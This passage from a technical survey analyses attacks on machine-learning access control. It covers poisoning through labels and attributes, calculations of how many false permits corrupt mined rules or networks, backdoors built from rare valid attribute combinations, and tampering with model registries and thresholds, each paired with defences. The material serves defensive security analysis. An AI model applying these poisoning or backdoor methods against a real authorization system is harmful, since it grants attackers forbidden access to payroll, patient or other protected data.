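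The loop weakens if the labels come from somewhere other than the model. Nobi and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the network on the decisions where role-based control overrules it. A false permit that the roles forbid would then enter the training data as a denial. But the network would also learn from outdated roles.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a well-known case of a learning loop that nobody supervised. It learned from live Twitter conversations, and users taught it to post racist messages. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) point out in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that Microsoft let the model update and return to service without human approval. They argue that reviewing the incoming data and each new version would have cost little compared with the damage to the company's reputation.

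Some designs for access control have a similar loop. *Machine Learning in Access Control* describes ML-AC, a system by Argento and colleagues (2018) that monitors how often users make requests, how much data they take and from where. ML-AC builds a profile of each user and changes the access rules automatically while it is running. An employee's ordinary conduct is therefore training data, and she can supply as much of it as she likes.

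### What attackers want, know and can change

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The strategy is the attack itself, and it depends on the other three. An attacker can use the gradients mentioned in the title to find which small changes to an input would most change the model's answer.

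Someone who attacks a learned access control system may want to gain access, to block other people's access, or to learn the policy or the private records behind it. Gaining access requires a false permit. Blocking access requires false denials, which could, for instance, keep doctors out of patient files until the hospital pays a ransom. False denials can also help an attacker gain access, because an administrator who sees many of them may lower the threshold for granting requests, which will let some forbidden requests through. Learning the policy can help an attacker prepare a later attack by revealing which accounts are worth stealing, such as those that can open the payroll system.

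A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, and a black-box attacker can only send requests and see the answers. Many attackers would fall between the two. Apruzzese and colleagues follow Šrndić and Laskov in separating knowledge of the training data, the features and the algorithm, and an attacker on access control could easily have one without the others. User 1011 knows her own department, can guess that the model uses it, and knows which colleagues can delete files, but she may know nothing about neural networks. An engineer at the company that supplied the model may know every detail of its design but nothing about the employees whose access it controls.

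Requesters also get unusually clear feedback, since a person who asks for a file learns at once whether she can open it. By contrast, Apruzzese and colleagues describe "invisible" machine learning systems, such as those that manage a network, whose ordinary users may learn what the system decided only after a long delay, or never.

The attacker's power is the set of records, attributes and files they can change. An ordinary employee can change very little but has plenty of time. She can make legitimate requests for months, note the answers, and vary a few of her attributes, such as her working hours or the device she uses, but she cannot change her department without help.

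An administrator of one attribute database can change a field for anyone in the company, but only the fields in that database. In their experiment with replaced attributes, Nobi and colleagues first changed one value belonging to the resource and one belonging to the user. Because of this limit, an administrator of the HR database could have made only the second change. The limit doesn't protect every request, because the two values that gave Carol access to projectC were both her own.

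The model supplier can tamper with the model before the company has anything to monitor. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how attackers can cooperate, observes that whoever provides a model could hide a backdoor in its architecture, although a change in the model's capacity might reveal it. People who provide only data and clients who only send requests cannot alter the model's design. After delivery, a supplier's power depends largely on whether the company accepts its updates.

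An outsider with a stolen account can open everything its owner can, which may be all he needs. If it isn't, he is in a weak position to attack the model, because he knows little about the organization, may have only hours before the owner notices, and cannot edit attributes unless the owner could. He may well find it easier to steal a second account.

These people can also work together. Duddu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends a model many queries while searching for an input that fools it. He has no use for most of the answers, but he could sell them to someone who wants to copy the model. One attacker might also corrupt the training data so that the model memorizes more of its records, which makes it easier for another to find out later whose records the data contains. Inside a company, an HR administrator could change a field, and the employee who benefits could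 then make the request. Each person's log entries might look normal on their own.

### The attacks at each stage

Most of the attacks in the table have standard names. Poisoning corrupts training records so that the model learns a wrong decision. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Evasion changes the input to a trained model, and model extraction rebuilds the model or its policy from the model's answers. The names for attacks on private data depend on what the attacker learns. Membership inference reveals whether a record was in the training data, attribute inference reveals a person's sensitive attribute, distribution inference reveals the overall make-up of the data, and data reconstruction recovers the records themselves.

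| Stage | Attack | Power needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Poisoning through attributes | Edit user or resource attributes before training | Wrong decisions about similar users or resources |
| Labelling | Poisoning through labels | Approve requests or edit past decisions | False permits or false denials |
| Encoding | Tampering with the category table | Edit the encoding files | Wrong decisions in either direction |
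| Training | Backdoor through data | Add or change training records | False permit when the trigger is present |
| Training | Backdoor through the model | Supply the model or alter the training program | False permit when the trigger is present |
| Validation | Tampering with the test | Choose or edit test records | A faulty model goes into use |
| Deployment | Model replacement | Write to the stored model | Any decision the attacker wants |
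| Deployment | Evasion | Change attributes after training | False permit or false denial |
| Deployment | Attribute hiding | Withhold or delete attributes | False permit |
| Deployment | Model extraction | Send many requests and see the answers | A copy of the model or policy |
| Deployment | Membership, attribute or distribution inference | Send requests and see answers or scores | Facts about people in the training data |
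| Deployment | Data reconstruction | Send requests and see answers or scores | Recovered training records |
| Logging | Log tampering | Edit or delete entries | Hidden false permits and wrong future labels |
| Retraining | Poisoning through use | Make requests that enter the training data | Gradual change in later decisions |

Experiments on access control cover only a small part of this list. The 2025 edition of *Machine Learning in Access Control*, whose literature search ran through 2024, found one study of attacks on models that make access decisions. The attacks manipulated user and resource information to gain access in simulated systems. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati have since measured the effect of wrong labels on the E-Document classifier.

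Most of the other evidence comes from other classifiers, often image classifiers. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks or defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% focused on computer vision and 89% evaluated only neural networks. An image attack can change thousands of pixels slightly, whereas user 1011 has only eight values, most of them categories. An attacker needs no machine learning to tamper with the category table, the test records or the log, so ordinary controls on who can edit files should protect these as well as they protect any other files.

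### How likely the attacks are

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics. In the few recorded failures of machine learning systems, people mostly guessed or followed a rule of thumb instead of exploiting the model's mathematics. One of the paper's case studies examined a commercial phishing page detector and found a lack of evidence of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail).

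Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave an economic explanation in a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He said that computing the altered input takes few resources, but building a tool that produces many different attacks that share no obvious mark takes a lot. He also asked why a company should prioritize this threat when many attacks that are more common already get through.

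In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants did not know how to respond to attacks on their models, and their main worry was poisoning. Raff and colleagues consider this worry largely misplaced. For an average company, they rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical, and theft of models or data as solvable with existing tools. They rate evasion as realistic unless it requires white-box knowledge. They consider all white-box attacks impractical because someone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, a person who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could probably alter the written diagnosis instead.

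Raff and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement, not on counts of attacks. They cite one measurement, by Richards and colleagues (2021), in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. A one-in-three chance might still be enough for an employee who wants a single file and can try several times, although every refusal would leave a log entry.

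Raff and colleagues also work out when a company should pay for a robust model, meaning one that an attacker cannot easily fool. Robust models tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the normal model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of requests that are attacks. Every attack succeeds against the normal model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong as often as other requests. If an ordinary error costs 1 and a successful attack costs *r*, the average costs per request are:

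- Normal model: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *rp*
- Robust model: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *rp*(1 − *A* + *z*)

When the two kinds of error cost the same (*r* = 1), the robust model is cheaper if *z* is less than *pA*. In Raff and colleagues' example, the normal model is 95% accurate and one request in a hundred is an attack. The robust model is then worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, even before counting the cost of training it.

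Assuming that all errors do equal harm is unrealistic for access control. An attacker picks the request that is worth most to him, while many ordinary errors are false denials that a phone call can fix. Raff and colleagues make a similar point about loans, where an honest borrower may return money lent by mistake but a fraudster may move it abroad. With unequal harms, the same two expressions limit *z* to *rpA*/(1 − *p* + *rp*). If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the model in the example could lose 8.7 points and still be worth having. But if only one request in 10,000 is an attack, the limit falls to about a tenth of a point. So a high reward for the attacker is not enough to justify a robust model if attacks are very rare.

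The extra computation needed for robust training is a weaker objection in access control than elsewhere. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, which would be prohibitive for a large model. But Nobi and colleagues trained their networks on one graphics processor, with at most about 26,000 tuples, and many companies could probably afford a hundred times that much computation.

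Some of the cheaper defences that Raff and colleagues recommend also give less protection in access control. They suggest putting a barrier in front of the model, such as requiring a credit card or a security key before anyone can send input. Access control already has such a barrier in authentication, but the ordinary employee and the dishonest administrator can both get past it because they have valid accounts.

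The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an attack on a model need not be sophisticated. Suppose an employee persuades an HR clerk to change her department code to match a colleague's, and the model then grants her access. She has carried out an evasion attack without computing anything. Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence suggests that this kind of attack is more likely than the mathematical kind. Robust training may do little to stop it, since her record can now be identical to a legitimate department member's. Stricter control over who can edit the department field would help more. It would be even simpler for her to ask for access. Most requests in the Kaggle data were granted, and although most of those were presumably legitimate, a dishonest request with a plausible reason might well succeed.

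Raff and colleagues exempt three groups from their advice to do without robust models: governments and their suppliers, companies whose models become part of other companies' software, and organizations such as banks where a successful attack pays well. A model that controls access to a bank's payment system clearly falls within these exceptions, but one that controls access to the bank's meeting-room calendar probably doesn't need the same protection.

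Known incidents offer only indirect evidence about learned authorization. Raff and colleagues examine eight cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and none involves a model that decided what a user was authorized to do. The closest is a fraud against a government tax office in China, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021. The attackers used stolen photographs and deepfakes (synthetic images that imitate a real person) to pass a face recognition check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. The model checked identity, so the failure was in authentication. Raff and colleagues think that fingerprints, or cryptographic keys issued in person, would have prevented much of the fraud. Still, the criminals attacked a model because passing its check led directly to money.

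The eight cases are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. Raff and colleagues left out incidents that relied only on human effort, such as Tay, which resemble the simple attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues consider typical. There are also few known learned authorization systems that anyone could have attacked.

A company that did use such a model could estimate the attack rate, *p*, for itself. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of decisions, which puts an upper limit on *p*. If auditors examine 300 decisions and find no attacks, *p* is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attack-free decisions. If an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, a company might accept a loss of 8.7 points at the higher limit but almost none at the lower one, so a small audit may not settle whether a robust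 model is worth using. The auditors would also have to recognize an attack, which is difficult if all it leaves behind is a permit for someone whose department field looks correct.

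## Attacks on the records a model learns from

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training records. An attacker can change a record's label from deny to permit, which researchers call label flipping. He can also invent records, delete real ones, or alter the attributes attached to a correct label. He doesn't have to modify the model file, because the company's own training program produces a faulty model from the corrupted records.

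Access records also contain many errors that no attacker put there. Some are accidental, such as when an administrator clicks the wrong button. Others come from inherited over-provisioning, where people accumulate surplus access as they change jobs. If Alice can still open the sales invoices after leaving the sales team, the record of her access is accurate but conflicts with the organization's intended policy. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) describes how the permissions people use enter the logs as ground truth even as they drift from what managers believe the policy to be.

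A model can be biased even if every label is correct. *Machine Learning in Access Control* calls a model over-provisioned if it tends to grant unauthorized access, and attributes this to unbalanced training data or poor model design. Collecting more records of denied requests might correct that bias, but would not fix Alice's surplus permission.

Some methods assume that the records contain no such faults. *PAMMELA*, which trains a classifier on an existing attribute-based policy and uses the classifier to write new rules, treats that policy as correct and noise-free because the organization has presumably used it for some time. However, years of use do little to expose surplus permissions.

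Poisoning differs from random error because an attacker chooses which records are wrong. Suppose five records match a narrow rule and all five should be denials. If 15% of labels are wrong at random, the chance that at least four of the five appear as permits is about one in 450. An attacker who can edit four of those labels can produce that result every time, so a model that copes well with administrators' mistakes may still be easy to poison. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of research, defines robustness as correct output despite malicious changes and excludes natural noise.

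### How false records get in

*Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (Xu and Stoller, 2014) presents a policy miner whose inputs are a log of operations and a set of attribute data, either of which an attacker can corrupt.

An attacker who controls the log, or an application that reports to it, can write false entries directly. A flaw in an application can produce misleading entries without that control. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (Lin, Cheng and Mao, 2026) studies applications that check whether a user has signed in but not whether the object she requests belongs to her. Such a user can open a stranger's order by changing the order number in her request. The application responds normally, and the log records an ordinary successful read. A model trained on this log learns that she may read other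 people's orders.

A dishonest manager can approve false permits that look exactly like genuine ones, and a careless manager is nearly as useful to an attacker. In systems that learn from rewards, the people who judge the model's decisions have similar power, because they can reward it for granting access by falsely reporting that a refusal was wrong.

Someone who controls an attribute source can poison the data while leaving every label correct. Suppose the attacker works at a small site, and an HR clerk helps him by entering that site in the profiles of twenty payroll staff. These people have every right to open payroll files, and they go on doing so. The training data now link the attacker's site with payroll access, although an auditor who checked each permit would find nothing wrong. (If the clerk plants a value that serves as a secret trigger, the attack is a backdoor.)

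Attackers can also poison systems that update themselves by changing their behaviour gradually. ML-AC, which adjusts access rules to users' habits, sorts behaviour into normal and anomalous and watches for new clusters as habits change. It has to accept some change, or it would flag everyone who moved to a new project. A simpler system might flag any employee who downloads over 20% more than in the previous month. An employee who increased her downloads by 10% a month would never trigger it, and after a year she would be taking about three times as much as when she started. Comparing her with a fixed baseline as well would catch this, but it would also flag colleagues who download more because their work has grown. An attacker can shift a stored face template in the same gradual way if the system updates it after each login.

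### Attacks on one target and attacks on everyone

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, classifies attacks by the harm they do and by whom they affect. An integrity attack lets the attacker get past the system while it otherwise works normally. An availability attack stops the system from serving its legitimate users. Either kind can be targeted, affecting a particular user or service, or indiscriminate, affecting anyone.

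An employee who wants one payroll file needs a targeted integrity attack. She has good reason to leave the model's other decisions alone, since widespread mistakes would attract attention. An extortionist who wants to shut doctors out of patient records needs an availability attack, and he benefits from making the errors as widespread as possible.

Whether an attack is targeted or indiscriminate affects how many records the attacker has to corrupt and whether ordinary testing will find the attack. Twenty false records in a training set of 26,000 are less than 0.1% of the total. If they change the decision for only one employee and one resource, the model's overall accuracy will barely change. An indiscriminate attack has to lower that accuracy to succeed, so a company that tests each new model on trustworthy records has a fair chance of noticing it.

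### The price of a mined rule

Suppose a policy miner adopts a rule if at least 80% of the records that match its conditions are permits. The percentage of matching records that are permits is the rule's confidence, and the number of matching records is its support. An attacker wants a rule that lets staff in department 49 read payroll files, but the log's 40 matching records are all denials. If he can only add records, he needs at least 160 false permits, since 160/(160 + 40) = 0.8.

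The attacker needs fewer false permits if he aims for a narrower rule. Perhaps only five of the denials involve people in department 49 who also work at his site and joined in the same year as he did. A rule with all these conditions needs just 20 false permits. In general, overcoming *d* denials at a confidence threshold of θ takes *d*θ/(1 − θ) false permits, or four for every denial at 80%. The narrow rule grants access to few people, but the attacker only needs it to cover himself.

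An attacker who can edit existing labels needs fewer changes. Flipping 32 of the 40 denials, or four of the five, is enough, and the number of records stays the same. Surplus permissions also reduce the number of records an attacker has to add. If an old project has left 12 permits beside the five denials, the attacker has to add only eight.

An attacker therefore needs only a few false records to corrupt what the model learns about a rare combination of attributes. Requiring a minimum support is a weak safeguard because the attacker's own records count towards it. His 20 false permits and the five real denials give the rule a support of 25. Counting distinct users instead of records would be a better safeguard, because he would then need records for 20 different people.

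A high minimum also removes genuine rules. On a sample of the E-Document policy, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found that the median candidate rule for granting access matched 13 records, while the median candidate for denying it matched 412. If all 13 records are permits, four false denials lower the rule's confidence to 76% and the miner drops it. Overturning 412 denials would take 1,648 false permits. So for a typical rule in this policy, an attacker needs far fewer false records to take away legitimate access than to gain access that the policy forbids.

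Raising the confidence threshold to 90% would increase the number of false permits needed for the narrow rule from 20 to 45, but accidental labeling errors limit how high a company can set the threshold. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati prove that if a proportion ε of labels is flipped at random, a perfectly correct rule has an expected confidence of 1 − ε. With 15% of labels wrong, that is 85%, so most correct rules will miss a 90% threshold. A correct rule with 13 matching records has a 40% chance of passing by luck, but the chance falls to 2.5% with 200 records and to about two in a million with 1,000. The stricter threshold therefore throws out the best-supported rules and keeps some with few matching records, which are the easiest to corrupt.

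### What changes for a neural network

Every training record affects the same parameters in a neural network, so an attacker can't simply count matching records. A simplified case still gives a rough idea of how many false records an attack needs. Suppose *p* permits and *d* denials have identical attributes, and the network is flexible enough to give this combination its own score *s*. The cross-entropy loss for these records is −*p* ln(*s*) − *d* ln(1 − *s*), which is smallest when *s* = *p*/(*p* + *d*). To reach a threshold of 0.5, the attacker needs as many false permits as there are denials.

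Giving extra weight to permits during training is a common way to correct a model's bias towards refusing access, but it reduces the number of false permits an attacker needs much further. If each permit counts *w* times as much as a denial, the best score becomes *wp*/(*wp* + *d*). In E-Document, a program that balanced the two classes would set *w* to about 17, so three false permits would outweigh 40 denials.

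| Matching denials | Mined rule, 80% confidence | Mined rule, 90% confidence | Network, equal weights | Network, permits weighted 17 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 45 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 | 160 | 360 | 40 | 3 |
| 412 | 1,648 | 3,708 | 412 | 25 |

*False permits needed to obtain access, calculated from the formulas above.*

Real networks will depart from these figures in both directions, because the score for a rare combination also reflects records that share only some of its attributes. If department 49 has thousands of other denials for payroll files, they will pull the attacker's score down and he will need more false records. But records that resemble his can also help him, so he doesn't need twenty people with exactly his attributes. His false permits may also grant access to colleagues he didn't mean to help, which increases the risk that somebody notices. Nobody appears to have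 measured which of these effects is larger in access control.

An administrator might also question a mined rule that gives payroll access to people at one site who joined in a particular year, but the poisoned neural network contains no such rule for her to read.

### Refusals that never get a correct label

A company can't repair bad labels without knowing the right ones, and its log rarely contains them. If the model refuses user 1012 a file, the log records the refusal but not whether he should have had access. If his request succeeds, the log shows only that he opened the file. Lin and colleagues point out that the application that let him in may itself be faulty.

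Suppose the model wrongly refuses ten new analysts access to a dataset. Two complain, and an administrator lets them in. The other eight give up and ask a colleague for a copy. If the company treats all ten final outcomes as correct labels, only two are permits, and the next model will probably refuse an eleventh analyst too. If the company discards unchallenged refusals, only the two permits remain. But it would also lose most of its correct refusals, and the next model would lean towards granting everything.

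A person could review the eight refusals and label them properly, but the model was supposed to save that work. No easy experiment could replace the review. An online shop can show customers a few random products to learn what they like, but a company can't grant refused requests at random, since any of them might be a real breach.

These errors also affect which records exist. Analysts who expect a refusal stop requesting access, so later logs contain few records of people with their combination of attributes. An attacker then needs fewer false records to change the model's decision about that combination.

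An attacker can corrupt the training data by complaining. An employee whom the model has correctly refused can protest that she needs the file urgently. If a busy administrator overrides the refusal, the training data gain a false permit that looks like a human correction. If the company gives human corrections extra weight, on the reasonable view that people know better than the model, the false permit gets that extra weight too.

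### Experiments with corrupted records

There is little direct evidence on poisoning in access control. *Machine Learning in Access Control* found only one attack study, which altered the inputs to a trained model. Balogun, GhasemiGol and colleagues (2026), in *Toward secure and practical machine learning-based access control*, have since tested five deep learning models on synthetic and real data and found them generally vulnerable to black-box attacks, not poisoning.

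Lin and colleagues come closest to a poisoning experiment. Their monitor sits between users and a web application, with no access to the application's code, policy or ownership records. It learns which user may perform which action on which object from the requests and responses it observes, so an unauthorized request that succeeds could teach it to accept the next one.

The monitor has several protections against this. It decides each request using only earlier traffic, so a request can't count as evidence for its own approval. It treats new evidence as provisional and confirms a permission only when independent sources support it. It quarantines suspicious evidence and can undo what it learned from evidence that later proves bad.

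Lin and colleagues tested a prototype on 64,400 synthetic requests across five random seeds. With all protections on, the monitor learned no unauthorized permissions. When they removed either the independence requirement or the quarantine, the contamination rate rose to 100%. This all-or-nothing result suggests that the simulated attacks were very similar to one another. The test is therefore better evidence that both protections matter than that they would stop an attacker who knew about them.

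The monitor caught every unauthorized request but also flagged 33.65% of the legitimate ones. About six in ten of its alarms were false, judging by its F1 score of 56.63%. Lin and colleagues call the work an initial evaluation under controlled conditions.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured the effect of wrong labels on real policies, although the errors were random, not targeted. They trained their E-Document classifier and mined rules from the same 12,000 records, 15% of them mislabelled, then compared the two on the requests that the rules covered. The rules wrongly permitted 12.5% of forbidden requests, against 24% for the classifier, and also made fewer false denials. A rule pools the labels of all its matching records, so scattered errors tend to cancel out. The advantage depended on the amount of noise. With clean labels, the classifier made slightly fewer false permits than the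 rules, and with 25% of labels wrong, the rules also deteriorated badly.

Errors that cluster around particular users resemble poisoning more closely than independent errors do. In another test, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati took 400 correct rules and counted how many would pass a 90% confidence threshold with about 15% of labels wrong. The share that passed was 7% with independent errors and 30% with clustered ones. In the most extreme version, with errors confined to large groups of users, 73% passed. Clustering leaves most rules untouched and concentrates the damage in a few, so a company's average error rate is a poor guide to whether any particular rule is safe.

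Recent figures on deliberate label flipping come from other fields. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, poisoned three kinds of classifier that sorted images and news articles. None of the data were tables of attributes like those in access control, but one of the classifiers was a random forest, which several access control systems use. The experiment flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels in training sets of up to 15,000 examples, choosing either random examples or ones that a substitute model classified with high confidence.

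With 10% of labels flipped at random, the random forest lost only 0.21% of its accuracy on both image datasets. Two simpler classifiers, which draw a single straight boundary between classes, lost about 8% on the news data from random flips. When the attack targeted news examples that were classified with confidence, the random forest lost 13.68%. Its resistance to random errors was therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to chosen ones.

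The preprint's second method chose influential records to reduce overall accuracy. The preprint calls this targeted, but in Biggio and Roli's terms it is an indiscriminate attack. The results don't show how many records it would take to change the decision for one user without affecting others, which is the most important question for access control.

### Defences and where each one fails

A company can track the provenance of each label (who created it, when, and through which system) and require independent confirmation before a surprising permit enters the training data. If a manager turns out to be dishonest, the company can then find every record from that manager, but must also remove those records' effect from the trained model. Confirmation fails if the sources only look independent, as when two managers approve whatever the other asks for or one attacker uses two stolen accounts.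 Neither provenance nor confirmation helps with surplus access that everybody approved honestly years ago.

**Outlier filtering.** A simple filter removes a record if most of the records with similar attributes have the opposite label. It would remove ten false permits among 40 denials. But the attacker who adds 160 false permits makes permits the majority, and the filter then deletes the 40 genuine denials. The five denials in the narrow example are even easier to outnumber. Filters can also remove real exceptions, such as the one permit for a doctor who covers another ward in emergencies. A filter is most useful early, while the false records are still in the minority, so a company should compare new records with an older set it has already checked.

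**Limits on each source.** Suppose the miner counts no more than five permits from any one approver towards a rule. The attacker who needs 160 false permits must then control 32 approvers, which is probably hopeless. The one who needs 20 must control four, which is difficult but possible with stolen accounts. The limit causes trouble in small departments, where a single manager may properly approve everything. If she has approved 13 correct permits, the miner counts only five, and two denials are enough to bring the rule below 80%.

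**Robust training.** One method divides the training records into separate groups, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each false record added to the data can affect only the model trained on its group, so it can change at most one vote, regardless of the attacker's skill. If 60 of 100 models vote to deny a request, an attacker needs at least eleven false records to produce a majority for permitting it. A random forest also uses voting, but its trees are usually trained on examples drawn from the same pool, so one false record can affect many trees.

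The guarantee is weakest for rare combinations. If only five records describe people like the attacker, at least 95 of the 100 models were trained on none of them, so their votes are guesses based on less similar people, and the result may be wrong even if it is stable. The guarantee in this example also doesn't cover an attacker with 20 false records. Splitting the data leaves each model with less to learn from, which tends to reduce accuracy somewhat even without an attack.

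A company can estimate its exposure before relying on any of these defences. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring performance under attacks of increasing strength, because a classifier that is more accurate on clean data may deteriorate faster. For access control, the company could pick a few requests that must never succeed, add growing numbers of false permits to a copy of the training data, and retrain until the model grants one of those requests. The ordinary controls on the log may be enough if this takes 2,000 false permits from dozens of approvers, but if it takes only five, somebody should check every new permit for that resource by hand.

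## Attacks on training, stored models and updates

False training records can also plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until an input contains the attacker's trigger. Duddu and colleagues treat backdoors as a variant of poisoning in which the attacker puts the trigger into some of the training records. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph for an image classifier, or a combination of ordinary attribute values in access control.

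### A backdoor made of valid attributes

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees. About 5% work in Leeds, 4% are on secondment from another employer and 5% work at night. If these attributes are independent, about one person in 10,000 has all three, so the company may well have nobody on secondment in Leeds who works at night. The HR system would still accept a record for such a person, because each value is valid on its own.

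The attacker adds 60 false records to the company's 32,500 authorization tuples. The users in the false records have different departments and joining dates and request different resources, but all are on secondment in Leeds and work at night. Every false record is labelled permit. Apart from that label, the records share only the combination of secondment in Leeds and night work, so the training program can most easily reduce its loss on them by weighting that combination heavily towards permit. Duddu and colleagues observe that backdoors give the training data more rare cases, which models are prone to memorize.

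A network computes a score *s* from its log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). If a forbidden payroll request normally scores 0.02, its log-odds are about −3.9. A trigger that adds 8 raises them to 4.1, which is a score of 0.98. The request now passes a threshold of 0.5 and would also pass 0.9. A night worker in Leeds with a permanent contract doesn't have the full trigger, so the model should still refuse her.

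The usual accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor. The company holds back 20% of its records, or about 6,500, for testing. On average, fewer than one genuine record among them has the combination, and an error on one record would lower accuracy by only 0.015 percentage points. A random split also puts about 12 of the attacker's records in the test set. These are labelled "permit" and the model permits them, so the backdoor slightly raises the measured accuracy.

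Months later, an HR clerk sets the three values in an accomplice's profile for an afternoon. The accomplice opens the payroll files, and the clerk changes the profile back. Unless the log records the attributes he had at the time, an auditor will see only that an employee signed in and the model granted his request.

The company could search for triggers by taking a payroll request that must be refused and trying other attribute values. With eight user attributes of 50 values each, there are about 70,000 pairs of values and seven million triples. A small network can score that many requests, but somebody would have to interpret the results. In Nobi and colleagues' experiment, which involved no attack, replacing two values turned about a third of refusals into grants. A real trigger could go unnoticed among thousands of combinations that properly give access. A trigger that opens payroll files,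 source code and patient records would look suspicious, since few jobs need all three, but the attacker could plant one that works for only one resource.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with a backdoor in a model that makes access decisions. The evidence that backdoors work comes from other classifiers.

Ordinary poisoning is easier to discover by accident than a backdoor, because it makes the model wrong about people who already exist. If false records give everyone at a small site access to payroll, any of them might notice. A backdoor affects nobody until someone acquires the trigger. A badly written rule could have the same effect, for example if an administrator gave night workers on secondment in Leeds access to everything during an office move, then forgot about it. Her successor can read that rule and delete it, but an auditor who finds the same permission in a neural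 network can't tell from the model whether an attacker planted it or the network learned it from legitimate records of the move.

### Tampering that needs no false records

An attacker who can change the training software or the finished model does not need to alter the records, so auditing them will not reveal the attack.

Some companies might start with weights (a network's numerical settings) that a supplier has already trained, then fine-tune them on their own records. A backdoor in those weights can survive fine-tuning, especially if its trigger uses a category that appears in none of the company's records. When the inputs are rows of zeros and ones, the input for that category is always zero. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so ordinary gradient training leaves the category's first-layer weights unchanged. A trigger made of common values is less reliable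 for the attacker, because fine-tuning changes their weights and might weaken the backdoor. Pretrained weights are less useful in access control than in image recognition, since department 49 means something different in every company. A supplier that provides the whole authorization product is probably a greater risk.

A tampered library could add the attacker's 60 records in memory during training and leave the stored data clean. A change to the company's own training code can be much cruder, such as making permits count 170 times as much as denials instead of 17 times. In the simplified network described earlier, this raises the score for one permit among 40 denials from 0.30 to 0.81. It would cause false permits throughout the system, so a test on trustworthy records should catch it.

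Finished models usually go into a model registry, which stores each version and marks the one in use. An attacker who can write to the registry can replace the current model or switch back to last year's version, which still grants all the access the company has since revoked. If the decision threshold is a number in a settings file, an attacker might be able to leave the model unchanged and just lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

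| Tampering | Matching control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in pretrained weights | Train from scratch, or test the weights on requests that must fail | Triggers that the tests miss |
| Altered library | Use fixed, signed versions | A fault in the signed version |
| Altered training code | Have a second person review changes, and repeat the training | Collusion between author and reviewer |
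| Replaced or outdated model | Check the signature and version number | A faulty model that somebody signed |
| Changed threshold | Include the threshold in the signed release | A bad value chosen before signing |

To sign a model, the release team computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. The decision point checks the signature before loading the file, and the check fails if the file has changed since it was signed. The signature should also cover the threshold and the table that gives each category its position, or an attacker can change those instead. Earlier models also have valid signatures, so the decision point should refuse any version older than the one it last loaded.

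Reproducible training lets a second team rebuild the model from the same records, code and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training). A difference between the two models can expose a replaced file or a compromised training machine, although small differences may only reflect how the machines round numbers. The check misses the attack if both teams use the same poisoned records or the same tampered library. An engineer can also try many seeds and keep a model that favors him. If one in 20 untampered training runs produces a model that grants his borderline request, 60 runs with different seeds give him a 95% chance of finding such a model, and the second team will reproduce it. Somebody else should choose the seed before training begins.

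Separation of duties keeps one person from controlling the whole process. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define eight roles in *SecMLOps*, a framework for securing machine learning operations. These include data engineers, who manage the data pipeline, data scientists, who develop the models, and DevOps engineers, who handle automated release and monitoring. A dedicated security engineer tests the system and responds to incidents. They tried the framework on a pedestrian detection system, so their results provide little evidence about access control. In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles, and even in a large one, two people can collude.

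### When the policy changes

A legitimate update can also create false permits. With written rules, an administrator can revoke access by deleting a line. Nobi and colleagues point out that changing a neural network's policy means adjusting its weights, which they consider a significant challenge. Nobi, Krishnan, Huang and Sandhu devoted another 2022 paper, *Administration of Machine Learning Based Access Control*, to the problem.

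The administrator has to express the change as examples. To stop HR staff from reading sales invoices, she supplies authorization tuples in which people like Alice request invoices, each labeled "deny". The training program then adjusts the model until its decisions match the labels. If all her examples describe Alice's site, the model may not apply the change to HR staff elsewhere. If they are too varied, it may start denying access to people who should keep it.

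Random forests and deep networks such as ResNet, a design borrowed from image recognition, respond differently to new examples. A standard random forest keeps its existing trees unchanged. An administrator can add trees trained on the revocation, but 100 old trees that vote to permit will outvote 20 new ones that vote to deny. She would normally rebuild the forest instead, which is practical for datasets as small as those in published experiments. Fine-tuning a ResNet changes settings that affect many decisions at once. The network can learn the revocation quickly, but the next change may disturb what it learned. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. Nobi and colleagues suggest reducing it with methods from lifelong learning, which trains models on a series of tasks.

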